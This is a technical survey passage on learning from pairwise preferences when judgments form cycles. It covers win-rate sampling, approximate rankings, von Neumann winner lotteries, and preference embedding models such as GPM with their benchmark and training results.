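One reversed comparison can change which response has the most wins, but it changes a response's mean win rate by only 1/(K − 1). A method can therefore estimate mean win rates without seeing every pair, by comparing each response with randomly chosen opponents and calculating the share of comparisons it wins. Because the opponents are a random sample of the whole set, this share approaches the true mean win rate as comparisons accumulate, with no assumption about transitivity or the size of margins.

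Fearnley and Savani (2013), in *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries*, used this kind of sampling to estimate payoffs in games. They relied on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. For a win rate based on T comparisons, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Tε²). To make all K estimates accurate to within ε with 95% probability, each response needs

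T = ln(40K) / (2ε²)

comparisons. With 10,000 responses and ε = 0.1, that is about 645 per response and 6.5 million in total, while comparing all pairs would take 50 million.

Each response has to be compared with randomly chosen others. If each were compared only with its neighbours in a list, a weak response next to other weak ones would look strong. Knockout and Swiss tournaments have the same problem because they match winners with winners.

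A mean win rate also doesn't show whether a cycle produced it. The three responses in the 70% cycle from the opening section each have a mean win rate of 0.5, as would three evenly matched responses.

### Rankings that tolerate cycles

If the verdicts contain a cycle, no ranking can agree with all of them, so a sensible goal is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest. This is NP-hard even when all the verdicts are available, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large set.

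QuickSort gives a reasonable approximation with few comparisons. It picks a random response as the pivot, puts the responses that beat it above and those that lose to it below, then repeats this within each group. For 16 responses with a consistent order, this takes about 51 comparisons on average. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2018) builds on an earlier proof that QuickSort contradicts, on average, at most three times as many verdicts as the best ranking does. The guarantee covers the ranking as a whole, not the top place. Beretta and colleagues point out that the champion ends up below any pivot that beats it.

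Ailon's algorithm finds a ranking that contradicts at most 1 + ε times as many verdicts as the best ranking does. Suppose the best ranking of 1,000 responses contradicts 500 of the 499,500 verdicts. With ε = 0.1, the goal is a ranking that contradicts at most 550. Sampling pairs uniformly at random doesn't easily achieve this, because even a sample that estimates every ranking's error rate to within one percentage point could favour a ranking with thousands of extra contradictions.

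Ailon's method starts with the QuickSort ranking and samples comparisons to estimate the share of verdicts that the ranking contradicts. If the share is large, cycles are so common that every ranking of those responses will contradict many verdicts, so the method keeps the responses together as one block. A random sample of verdicts is enough to order that block, because the sampling error is small compared with the contradictions that no ranking can avoid. If the share is small, the method samples more comparisons to find single responses that it can move up or down to reduce the contradictions. It then splits the improved ranking near the middle and repeats the process on each part.

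This produces an ordered series of blocks and uses on the order of K log⁵ K / ε⁶ comparisons. Ordering the responses within the larger blocks is still computationally hard, but it needs at most about K log K / ε⁶ more comparisons. For practical use, Ailon suggests giving the sampled verdicts to a standard learning algorithm that scores responses by their features.

Ailon presents this as an answer to researchers who avoided pairwise labels because the number of pairs grows with K². He quotes Crammer and colleagues, who called the approach time-consuming for that reason, and calls this "fear of quadraticity" "unfounded". He is right about the growth rate, since K log⁵ K eventually falls far below K². But the bound also includes a factor of 1/ε⁶, which is a million at ε = 0.1. Ignoring constants, the bound then falls below the number of pairs only when K reaches tens of trillions. Even at ε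 = 0.5, K must reach about 400 million. The method may need fewer comparisons than the bound, but the proof gives no reason to expect a saving for groups of 16 responses, where QuickSort alone is far more practical.

### Lotteries that no response beats

A von Neumann winner, the lottery that no response beats more than half the time, gives each response i a probability pᵢ such that, for every response j,

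Σᵢ pᵢ P(i, j) ≥ ½.

Such a lottery always exists. Suppose two players each choose a response, and the player whose response the judge prefers wins. Because the rules are the same for both players, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each can guarantee winning at least half the time by choosing at random with the right probabilities.

The von Neumann winner's probabilities can differ sharply from the mean win rates. In the uneven cycle used earlier, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%, so A has the highest mean win rate. But the von Neumann winner gives C a probability of two thirds, and A and B one sixth each. A player who chose A too often would lose to an opponent who always chose C. B is the only response that beats C, but choosing B often is risky because it loses to A 90% of the time.

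Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023 as a way to train a language model to be this lottery. A language model can serve as a lottery because it draws its responses at random. The goal is a model whose responses are at least as likely to win as those of any other model in a head-to-head comparison. A language model can write far too many responses to compare them all, so the method relies on samples and a learned preference model.

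For K fixed responses, an approximate von Neumann winner is one that no response beats with a probability above ½ + ε. Fearnley and Savani describe a result by Goldberg and Roth that finds one with on the order of K log K / ε² comparisons. It uses a standard technique called multiplicative weights, which can work like this:

1. Give all K responses equal weights.
2. Draw one response at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
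3. Compare all K responses with the one drawn, and slightly increase the weights of those that win.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the order of log K / ε² times, then average the probabilities from all the rounds.

If one response could beat the averaged lottery by a wide margin, it would have won many of its comparisons in earlier rounds. Its weight would then have grown until it was drawn often, and its margin over the lottery would have shrunk. Each round takes about K comparisons, and the number of rounds grows only with log K. One noisy verdict per comparison is enough, because the errors average out over the rounds.

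This saving depends on choosing which entries to check at random. Fearnley and Savani proved that a method without randomness can need on the order of K² queries for any fixed tolerance below ½. An opponent who can predict which entries the method will check can hide an important one in the unchecked entries.

Finding a high-precision solution takes on the order of K² queries, even for randomized methods. The proof uses games in which one of a player's options never loses and each of the others loses to exactly one of the opponent's options, chosen at random. A sufficiently precise solution must choose the unbeaten option more than half the time, so the method has to identify it. To do that, it must rule out the other K − 1 options by finding each one's single loss, which takes about K/2 tries per option on average. The bound applies at a tolerance of 1/(6K), which is about 0.01 for 16 responses.

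Both of these lower bounds are for games in which the players' payoffs add up to a constant. Preference matrices are a special case, because both players have the same options. Dey's work covers preferences directly, for judges whose verdicts never vary. Suppose there are two equal groups of responses, each response beats half of the others in its own group, and the first group has won every comparison so far between the groups. If it wins the rest too, the von Neumann winner includes only responses from the first group. But if the method has checked fewer than half of the pairs between the groups, the second group could still win a majority of them, and the von Neumann winner would then have to include at least one of its members. So even finding out which responses the von Neumann winner includes takes on the order of K² comparisons.

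The worst case arises only when the lottery is spread over many responses. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria* that if only k responses ever have positive probability, an exact solution needs on the order of K × k⁵ queries, multiplied by two logarithmic factors. For a cycle of three responses, k⁵ is 243. Ignoring constants, the algorithm then needs fewer queries than comparing all pairs only above roughly 185,000 responses. If those three responses also beat all the others, the pool method needs only 65 comparisons at K = 16, and the results of the three comparisons among them determine the lottery.

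### Where the savings begin

For a judge whose verdicts never vary, comparing every pair once gives exact mean win rates and an exact von Neumann winner. The approximate methods save comparisons only if K log K / ε² is smaller than K(K−1)/2. With ε = 0.1, natural logarithms and no constants, that happens only above roughly 1,500 responses:

| K | All pairs | K ln K / ε² at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
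| 16 | 120 | 4,436 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 26,617 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 690,776 |
| 1,500 | 1,124,250 | 1,096,983 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 9,210,340 |

A tolerance of 0.2 lowers the threshold to about 285 responses, and one of 0.05 raises it to about 7,100. For mean win rates, each verdict can count towards the estimates for both responses, and the 95% guarantee then takes fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs once there are about 500 responses or more. All these thresholds are far above the 8 or 16 responses per prompt typical in training.

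When verdicts are noisy, approximate goals become worthwhile in much smaller groups. Suppose a developer collects human votes on 16 responses and wants estimates within 0.1 of the true probabilities, using two standard errors as the margin. Each estimate then takes about 100 votes. Estimating the whole preference matrix, which has 120 pairs, takes 120 × 100 = 12,000 votes. Estimating the 16 mean win rates takes only 800, because each response needs 100 votes and every vote counts for two responses. The developer could collect those 800 votes by going through all 120 pairs six or seven times. Six or seven votes are far too few to measure any one pair accurately, so the developer would learn the mean win rates but could not reliably tell which responses form cycles.

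## Can a model represent cycles while reading each response only once?

A model can represent cycles while reading each response only once if it gives each response several numbers instead of one. Preference embedding models do this, and one reproduced artificial cycles perfectly. Its advantage on ordinary preferences is much less certain, because a retrained scalar reward model scored within about one percentage point of it on a standard benchmark.

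### From a reward to a direction

Zhang and colleagues introduced the General Preference embedding Model (GPM) in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. In its smallest version, a language model reads the prompt and one response, then outputs two numbers, a and b. The preference score of response i over response j is

s(i, j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ,

and the probability that i beats j is σ(s), using the same logistic function as the Bradley-Terry model.

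Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of GPM's score, so the probabilities of i beating j and of j beating i always add up to 1, and a response has exactly a 50% chance against itself. Unlike a pairwise judge, which may give a different result when the responses swap places, GPM needs to be run in only one order.

Zhang and colleagues write the formula with a matrix R, whose rows are (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying a vector by R rotates it 90 degrees anticlockwise, and the score is the dot product of i's rotated vector with j's vector. R is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping its rows and columns negates every entry.

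GPM gives every vector a length of one, so in two dimensions a response is simply a direction. If θ is its angle, the score is sin(θⱼ − θᵢ). Each response beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. Three evenly spaced directions reproduce the 70% cycle from the opening section:

| Response | Angle | Vector | Score against the next | Chance of beating the next |
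|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) | 0.866 over B | 70% |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.866) | 0.866 over C | 70% |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) | 0.866 over A | 70% |

Five directions spaced 72° apart give the circle of five from the previous section. Each response beats the next one 72% of the time and the one after that 64% of the time.

If all the directions fit within half a turn, the responses have a consistent order with no cycles. If the directions were random, a quarter of all trios would form cycles, the same share as if each comparison were decided by a coin flip. The model can therefore also produce cycles by mistake, which a scalar reward model never does.

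The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which b is 1 for every response and a is the response's reward, so the score becomes aᵢ − aⱼ. These vectors have different lengths, so the unit-length version can only approximate a Bradley-Terry model in two dimensions. With four numbers per response, it can match one exactly as long as the rewards stay within fixed limits. The third number brings each vector to unit length, and the fourth is zero.

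Larger versions of GPM use several planes, with two numbers per response in each. The total score is

s(i, j) = λ₁(x) s₁(i, j) + … + λₖ(x) sₖ(i, j),

where s₁ is the score in the first plane and λ₁(x) is a weight that the model computes from the prompt x alone. One plane might capture accuracy and another style, with accuracy counting for more in a tax question and style in a wedding toast. Developers don't assign these meanings. Training has to find useful planes from ordinary pairwise labels.

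The weights also control how strong a preference can be. With unit vectors and weights of 1, no score exceeds 1, so no probability exceeds 73%. Zhang and colleagues divide the scores by 0.1 during training, which raises that limit to almost 100%. With the three directions in the table, each response would then have a 99.98% chance of beating the next.

### What one reading per response saves

To compare 16 responses, GPM runs the model 16 times, while a pairwise judge runs 120 times. GPM still computes 120 scores, but with eight numbers per response, each score takes only about 20 arithmetic operations, so all 120 take about 2,400. An 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 16 trillion operations to read one response of 1,000 tokens. The number of scores grows with the square of the number of responses, but computing them would take as many operations as reading the responses only if there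 were more than a trillion responses.

Computing a response's average score against a group takes even less work. The formula is linear, so a developer can average the group's vectors and compute one score against the result. Applying the logistic function to that score does not generally give the mean win rate, because the function is not linear.

None of this reduces the number of human labels. A dataset with one labelled pair per prompt also contains no complete cycles, so a model trained on it can learn cyclic preferences only by combining evidence from different prompts.

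### How many numbers a response needs

Zhang and colleagues proved that vectors of this kind can reproduce any table of preference scores among K responses. Vectors of 2K numbers are always enough, and K numbers are enough when K is even. The vectors can therefore represent any pattern of cycles, as long as no preference probability is exactly 0 or 1.

The proof for 2K numbers builds each response's vector from the pairwise scores that the vectors are meant to reproduce. Half of the vector marks which response it is, and the other half lists that response's scores against all the others, divided by two. The theorem therefore shows that suitable vectors exist, but not that a language model could work them out from the text of one response.

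Shorter vectors restrict the table. With 16 responses there are 120 independent preferences, and the length of the vectors determines how many of them can vary freely:

| Numbers per response | Free entries out of 120 |
|---|---|
| 1 (Bradley-Terry) | 15 |
| 2 | 29 |
| 4 | 54 |
| 6 | 75 |
| 8 | 92 |
| 16 | 120 |

These counts allow vectors of any magnitude, so GPM's unit vectors are somewhat less flexible. Zhang and colleagues tested two to eight numbers per response. That could be plenty if people's preferences depend on a few trade-offs, but it can't represent every possible matrix.

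*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that a model with only two numbers per response can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. The two numbers give each response a direction in the plane. A response beats only those in the half-turn ahead of it, and no half-turn contains every member of a cycle. So if three good answers form a cycle and a fourth is better than all of them, the model must get at least one pair wrong.

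A second plane solves this problem. The three answers form their cycle in the first plane and point in the same direction in the second, where the fourth answer points a quarter-turn clockwise from them. With unit vectors and weights of 1, each answer in the cycle can beat the next 61% of the time, and the fourth can beat all three 67% of the time.

But larger cycles cause the same difficulty. Suppose five responses form a circle in which each beats the next two by the same margin. Reproducing those margins uses all four dimensions, and the five vectors sum to zero. Any sixth response then has an average score of zero against the five, so it can't beat them all.

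*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes adding an ordinary reward to the cyclic score:

s(i, j) = rᵢ − rⱼ + cyclic score(i, j).

A response that beats all the others gets a high reward, no matter how complicated the cycle among the others is. This hybrid needs only one more number per response and still reads each response once.

### Where the formula came from

Chen and Joachims proposed this kind of score in 2016 to predict the results of games. In their "blade-chest" model, each player has one list of numbers for attack (the blade) and another for vulnerability (the chest). Player i's score against player j is i's blade multiplied by j's chest, minus j's blade multiplied by i's chest. Renaming the lists a and b gives GPM's formula, without the prompt weights. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to Peter Fishburn's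 work on cyclic preferences in the early 1980s.

Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2018 how to split a table of game results into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Their method averages each player's scores against all players, including a score of zero against itself. For each pair, the transitive part is the difference between the two players' averages, and the cyclic part is the rest of the score.

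In the uneven cycle from earlier sections, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. The scores are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The averages are 0.60 for A, 0 for C and −0.60 for B, so the transitive part ranks the responses A, C, B. Subtracting the transitive part leaves a score of 1.00 for A over B, B over C and C over A. The original preferences therefore combine a consistent order with an even cycle in which each response would beat the next 73% of the time.

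Unlike blade-chest, which has to learn a player's vectors from that player's past games, GPM uses a language model to compute them from text. This new step lets GPM score a response that nobody has compared with any other.

### Tests on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues built their cycles from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses rated on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt that formed a cycle when the criterion changed from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on truthfulness, and C might beat A on helpfulness. Each of the four resulting datasets left out one criterion and had between 216 and 363 examples.

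GPM predicted 100% of the test preferences on all four datasets. A Bradley-Terry model with the same 2-billion-parameter base model predicted 50.0% on one dataset and between 61.6% and 62.9% on the other three. A consistent ranking can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so those three scores are close to the maximum of 66.7%. Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, which accurately describes only the 50.0% score.

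The test shows that GPM can represent cycles, but gives little evidence that it would recognise one in new data. The test pairs differed from the training pairs but came from the same small datasets, which training went through 50 times. If the training data included two pairs from a trio, the model could have predicted the third by learning that every trio forms a cycle. The cycles also don't come from anyone's overall preferences, because each label uses a different criterion.

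*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes a harder version with a fourth response that beats the other three on every criterion. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to identify the best response, which gave them three of the six pairs and left them at chance on the rest. They then learned the cycle and accuracy approached 100%, except for GPM with two numbers, which never learned it, consistent with the proof. The hybrid learned faster than GPM with four numbers and finished with higher accuracy.

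### Tests on ordinary preferences

Zhang and colleagues also trained GPM and Bradley-Terry models on the same 80,000 ordinary pairs and tested them on RewardBench. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* later retrained both kinds of model with code based on the original. The table shows average accuracy for models with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

| Numbers per response | 2 billion, original | 2 billion, retrained | 8 billion, original | 8 billion, retrained |
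|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bradley-Terry) | 74.9% | 79.8% | 90.6% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 91.1% |
| 4 | 80.4% | 80.8% | 91.6% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 82.3% | – | 91.9% | – |
| 8 | 81.0% | – | 91.9% | – |
| 2, plus a reward | – | 82.2% | – | 91.8% |
| 4, plus a reward | – | 81.8% | – | 92.0% |

In the original results, GPM led by 7.4 points with the smaller base model and 1.3 with the larger one. Retraining changed GPM's scores very little but raised the small Bradley-Terry model's score by almost five points. For GPM with two numbers per response, the lead with the smaller base model fell from 5.5 points to 1.2.

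Score scaling may explain the stronger baseline. The retraining divided both models' scores by 0.1, while the Bradley-Terry penalty that Zhang and colleagues describe does not include this division. If scaling is the reason, most of the original gap came from a poorly tuned baseline.

On RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark that mostly asks for the best of four responses, GPM had no clear advantage over Bradley-Terry. The best small GPM scored 56.4% and the small Bradley-Terry model 55.9%, while the larger models tied at 70.1%. The hybrid scored 57.6% at the small size and 71.0% at the larger one. Those gains are about as large as the effects of minor design choices, since removing single components of the hybrid changed its average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points.

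Neither benchmark can show whether representing cycles helps. RewardBench tests one choice between two responses to each prompt, and two responses can't form a cycle. Any improvement there must come from something else, such as the prompt-dependent weights or the extra numbers in the final layer.

### Training language models with the scores

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a training method, General Preference Optimization (GPO). In each round, the language model writes several responses to every prompt, and GPM computes each response's average score against the group. The update raises or lowers each response's log-probability in proportion to that average. An earlier method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), does the same with average win probabilities.

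In the 70% cycle, a language model that writes A, B and C equally often gets no update, because every average score is zero. This is correct, since the equal lottery is the von Neumann winner. If the model instead writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, C's average score is positive because C usually beats A, and B's is negative because B usually loses to A. In the next round, the model therefore writes C more often and B less often.

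The probabilities can keep cycling in this way, but their average over many rounds approaches an unbeaten lottery. Zhang and colleagues proved that the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The proof applies to the average of the models from all rounds, but their experiments ran for only three rounds and evaluated each round's model separately.

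GPO's target lottery also differs slightly from the von Neumann winner as this reference defines it, because GPO balances scores instead of win probabilities. In the uneven cycle, the target lottery gives C a probability of 73% instead of two thirds, and B beats that lottery 52% of the time.

In the experiments, GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' answers with its own reference answers on AlpacaEval 2. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a win rate that corrects for length. These are the results after three rounds:

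| Method and reward model size | Reward model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO, 2 billion | Bradley-Terry | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| GPO, 2 billion | GPM | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| GPO, 8 billion | Bradley-Terry | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| GPO, 8 billion | GPM | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |
| SPPO, 2 billion | Bradley-Terry | 42.1% | 40.0% | 2,136 |
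| SPPO, 2 billion | GPM | 45.6% | 36.1% | 2,498 |
| SPPO, 8 billion | Bradley-Terry | 40.9% | 42.6% | 1,948 |
| SPPO, 8 billion | GPM | 41.6% | 39.5% | 2,385 |

In the twelve such comparisons over all three rounds, GPM always produced the higher raw win rate but produced the lower length-controlled rate in ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may be better at recognising the value of comprehensive answers. The results on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, don't support that for the longest answers. After three rounds of GPO with the larger GPM, the language model scored 7.54 out of 10, compared with 8.03 before training and 8.26 for the model trained with Bradley-Terry rewards.

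*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* used a newer language model and three rounds of SPPO. GPM and Bradley-Terry rewards gave nearly equal length-controlled win rates, at 40.3% and 40.1% with the smaller reward models and 41.1% and 40.6% with the larger ones. The best results, 44.8% and 41.9%, came from the hybrid whose weights changed over time. Its cyclic part had a weight of zero in the first round and only 0.42 by the third, compared with 1.58 for the ordinary reward.

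Reversing that schedule, so that training began with the cyclic part alone, lowered the larger model's result from 41.9% to 38.7%. Constant, equal weights gave 40.6%. These experiments suggest that most of the useful signal came from the ordinary reward and that cycles contributed a small amount at most.

Umer and colleagues, who combined GPM with a version of GRPO, reported the largest gain. They generated eight responses per prompt and used GPM with three planes. For each plane, they computed every response's average score against the other seven, then rescaled these averages to have the same spread in all three planes. A response's advantage is the weighted sum of its rescaled averages.

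This method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward. Its answers were also shorter, at 1,600 tokens versus 1,893. Rescaling all the planes together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about four points and lengthened the answers to 2,104 tokens. Lowering the weight of any plane that began to dominate added 3.7 points by the third epoch.

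Cycles probably explain little of this gain. One plane can represent a cycle, but with one plane the win rate was only 44.2%, 2.3 points above the Bradley-Terry reward. Using three planes added another 12.3 points. In an even cycle, every response also has an average score of zero in the group, so the cycle contributes nothing to the update. More likely, separate rescaling stopped the language model from getting a high reward by improving just one quality, such as length. Training with three separately rescaled scalar rewards would help test this.

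Umer and colleagues used one starting model and one set of preference labels. Their figures for SPPO and GPO also match those of Zhang and colleagues, so these figures don't independently confirm the earlier results.

### Learning cycles from few labels

In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) studied how many comparisons it takes to estimate a preference matrix that may contain cycles when the estimate uses no text or other features.

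They assume that short vectors could nearly reproduce M, the K-by-K table of preference scores. Formally, they require the sum of M's singular values to be at most C × K. Each singular value measures how much one independent pattern contributes to the table, and C measures how complex the preferences are. If vectors of 2k numbers reproduce M exactly and no score exceeds m, then C = m√(2k) is large enough. The method chooses the table within this limit that makes the observed results most likely.

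Suppose each pair has a probability of about p of being compared, so that each response meets about pK opponents. Lee and Chen proved that, with high probability,

average squared error ≤ constant × C / √(pK),

where the error is the difference between the estimated and true preference probabilities, averaged over all pairs. The theorem requires p to be at least on the order of log K / K, or about log K opponents per response, which is the level at which random pairs start to connect the comparison graph.

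For a fixed complexity and accuracy, the number of opponents per response doesn't need to grow with K until log K exceeds it. The total number of labels therefore grows in proportion to K at first and to K log K eventually, even when the preferences contain cycles. However, according to the bound, halving the typical error takes 16 times as many labels, while halving the error for one pair by repeating its comparison takes only four times as many. Lee and Chen also proved that no method can improve on this rate for every table that meets their condition.

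With the minimum number of comparisons, log K opponents per response, the bound on the average error shrinks slowly as the number of responses K grows. Going from 100 to 10,000 responses reduces it by just 29%. Because the bound covers only the average, the estimates for particular pairs, including those that form a cycle, can still be wrong.

Lee and Chen tested the method on two sets of match results, holding back 30% of the matches:

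| | *StarCraft II* | Men's professional tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,958 | 723 |
| Share of pairs that had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Average number of opponents | 37 | 46 |
| Accuracy, low-rank model | 76.6% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

*StarCraft II* is a strategy game in which players choose among units that counter one another, so a player can beat a stronger opponent by having the right style. In the fitted model, 70% of trios of players violated a condition like strong stochastic transitivity, though many of those violations aren't cycles. The more flexible model gained 5.3 points on *StarCraft II* but lost 0.6 points on tennis, where a single ranking fits the results well.

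These datasets have far more items than a typical group of responses to one prompt. With 16 responses, representing each as a vector of just two numbers still leaves 29 quantities to estimate. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular number of labels would be enough.

A developer can avoid this by sharing information between prompts, as reward models do. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) represents each response as a known vector of d features, φ, and sets the preference score to φᵢᵀΘφⱼ, where Θ is a skew-symmetric d-by-d matrix that applies to every prompt. The size of Θ doesn't depend on the number of responses. With 36 features, it has 630 free parameters, or 69 if it has the simplest possible structure (rank 2). A scalar reward that weighs the same features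 has 36.

Lee and colleagues analysed a learner that collects one label at a time and updates Θ after each. They measured how far its choices fell short of an unbeaten strategy, under a penalty that discourages extreme strategies. This shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the error in Θ. As a result, the total shortfall after T labels grows only with (log T)² if the available responses cover all the features well. However, the bound also contains a factor of d⁴, which is about 1.7 million for 36 features.

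### What separate reading still misses

Preference embeddings can represent cycles, as a pairwise judge can, but they can't compare details across two responses. GPM computes each response's vector without reading the other response, so the vector must already capture anything that could matter against any opponent. Longer vectors don't help if the model can detect a mistake only by reading both responses together.

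The expressiveness theorem doesn't answer this objection, because its proof starts from the correct preferences and builds the vectors from them. The constructed cycles don't test it either. Their labels come from ratings of individual responses, so nobody had to compare two texts to find a detail.

Zhang and colleagues compared GPM only with Bradley-Terry models, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compared the hybrid with both. Umer and colleagues compared training methods. None of the three experiments included a pairwise judge trained on the same labels, so they don't show how much accuracy GPM loses by reading responses separately. The six-point gap in Landesberg's test of GPT-5 is only a rough guide to that loss, because the separate scores in that test were single numbers from a general-purpose model.

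A fair test would train a preference embedding model and a reasoning judge of the kind described in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) from the same base model on the same labels. It would then test both on two sets of new prompts, one with naturally occurring cycles and one with pairs of responses that differ in a single easily missed detail.
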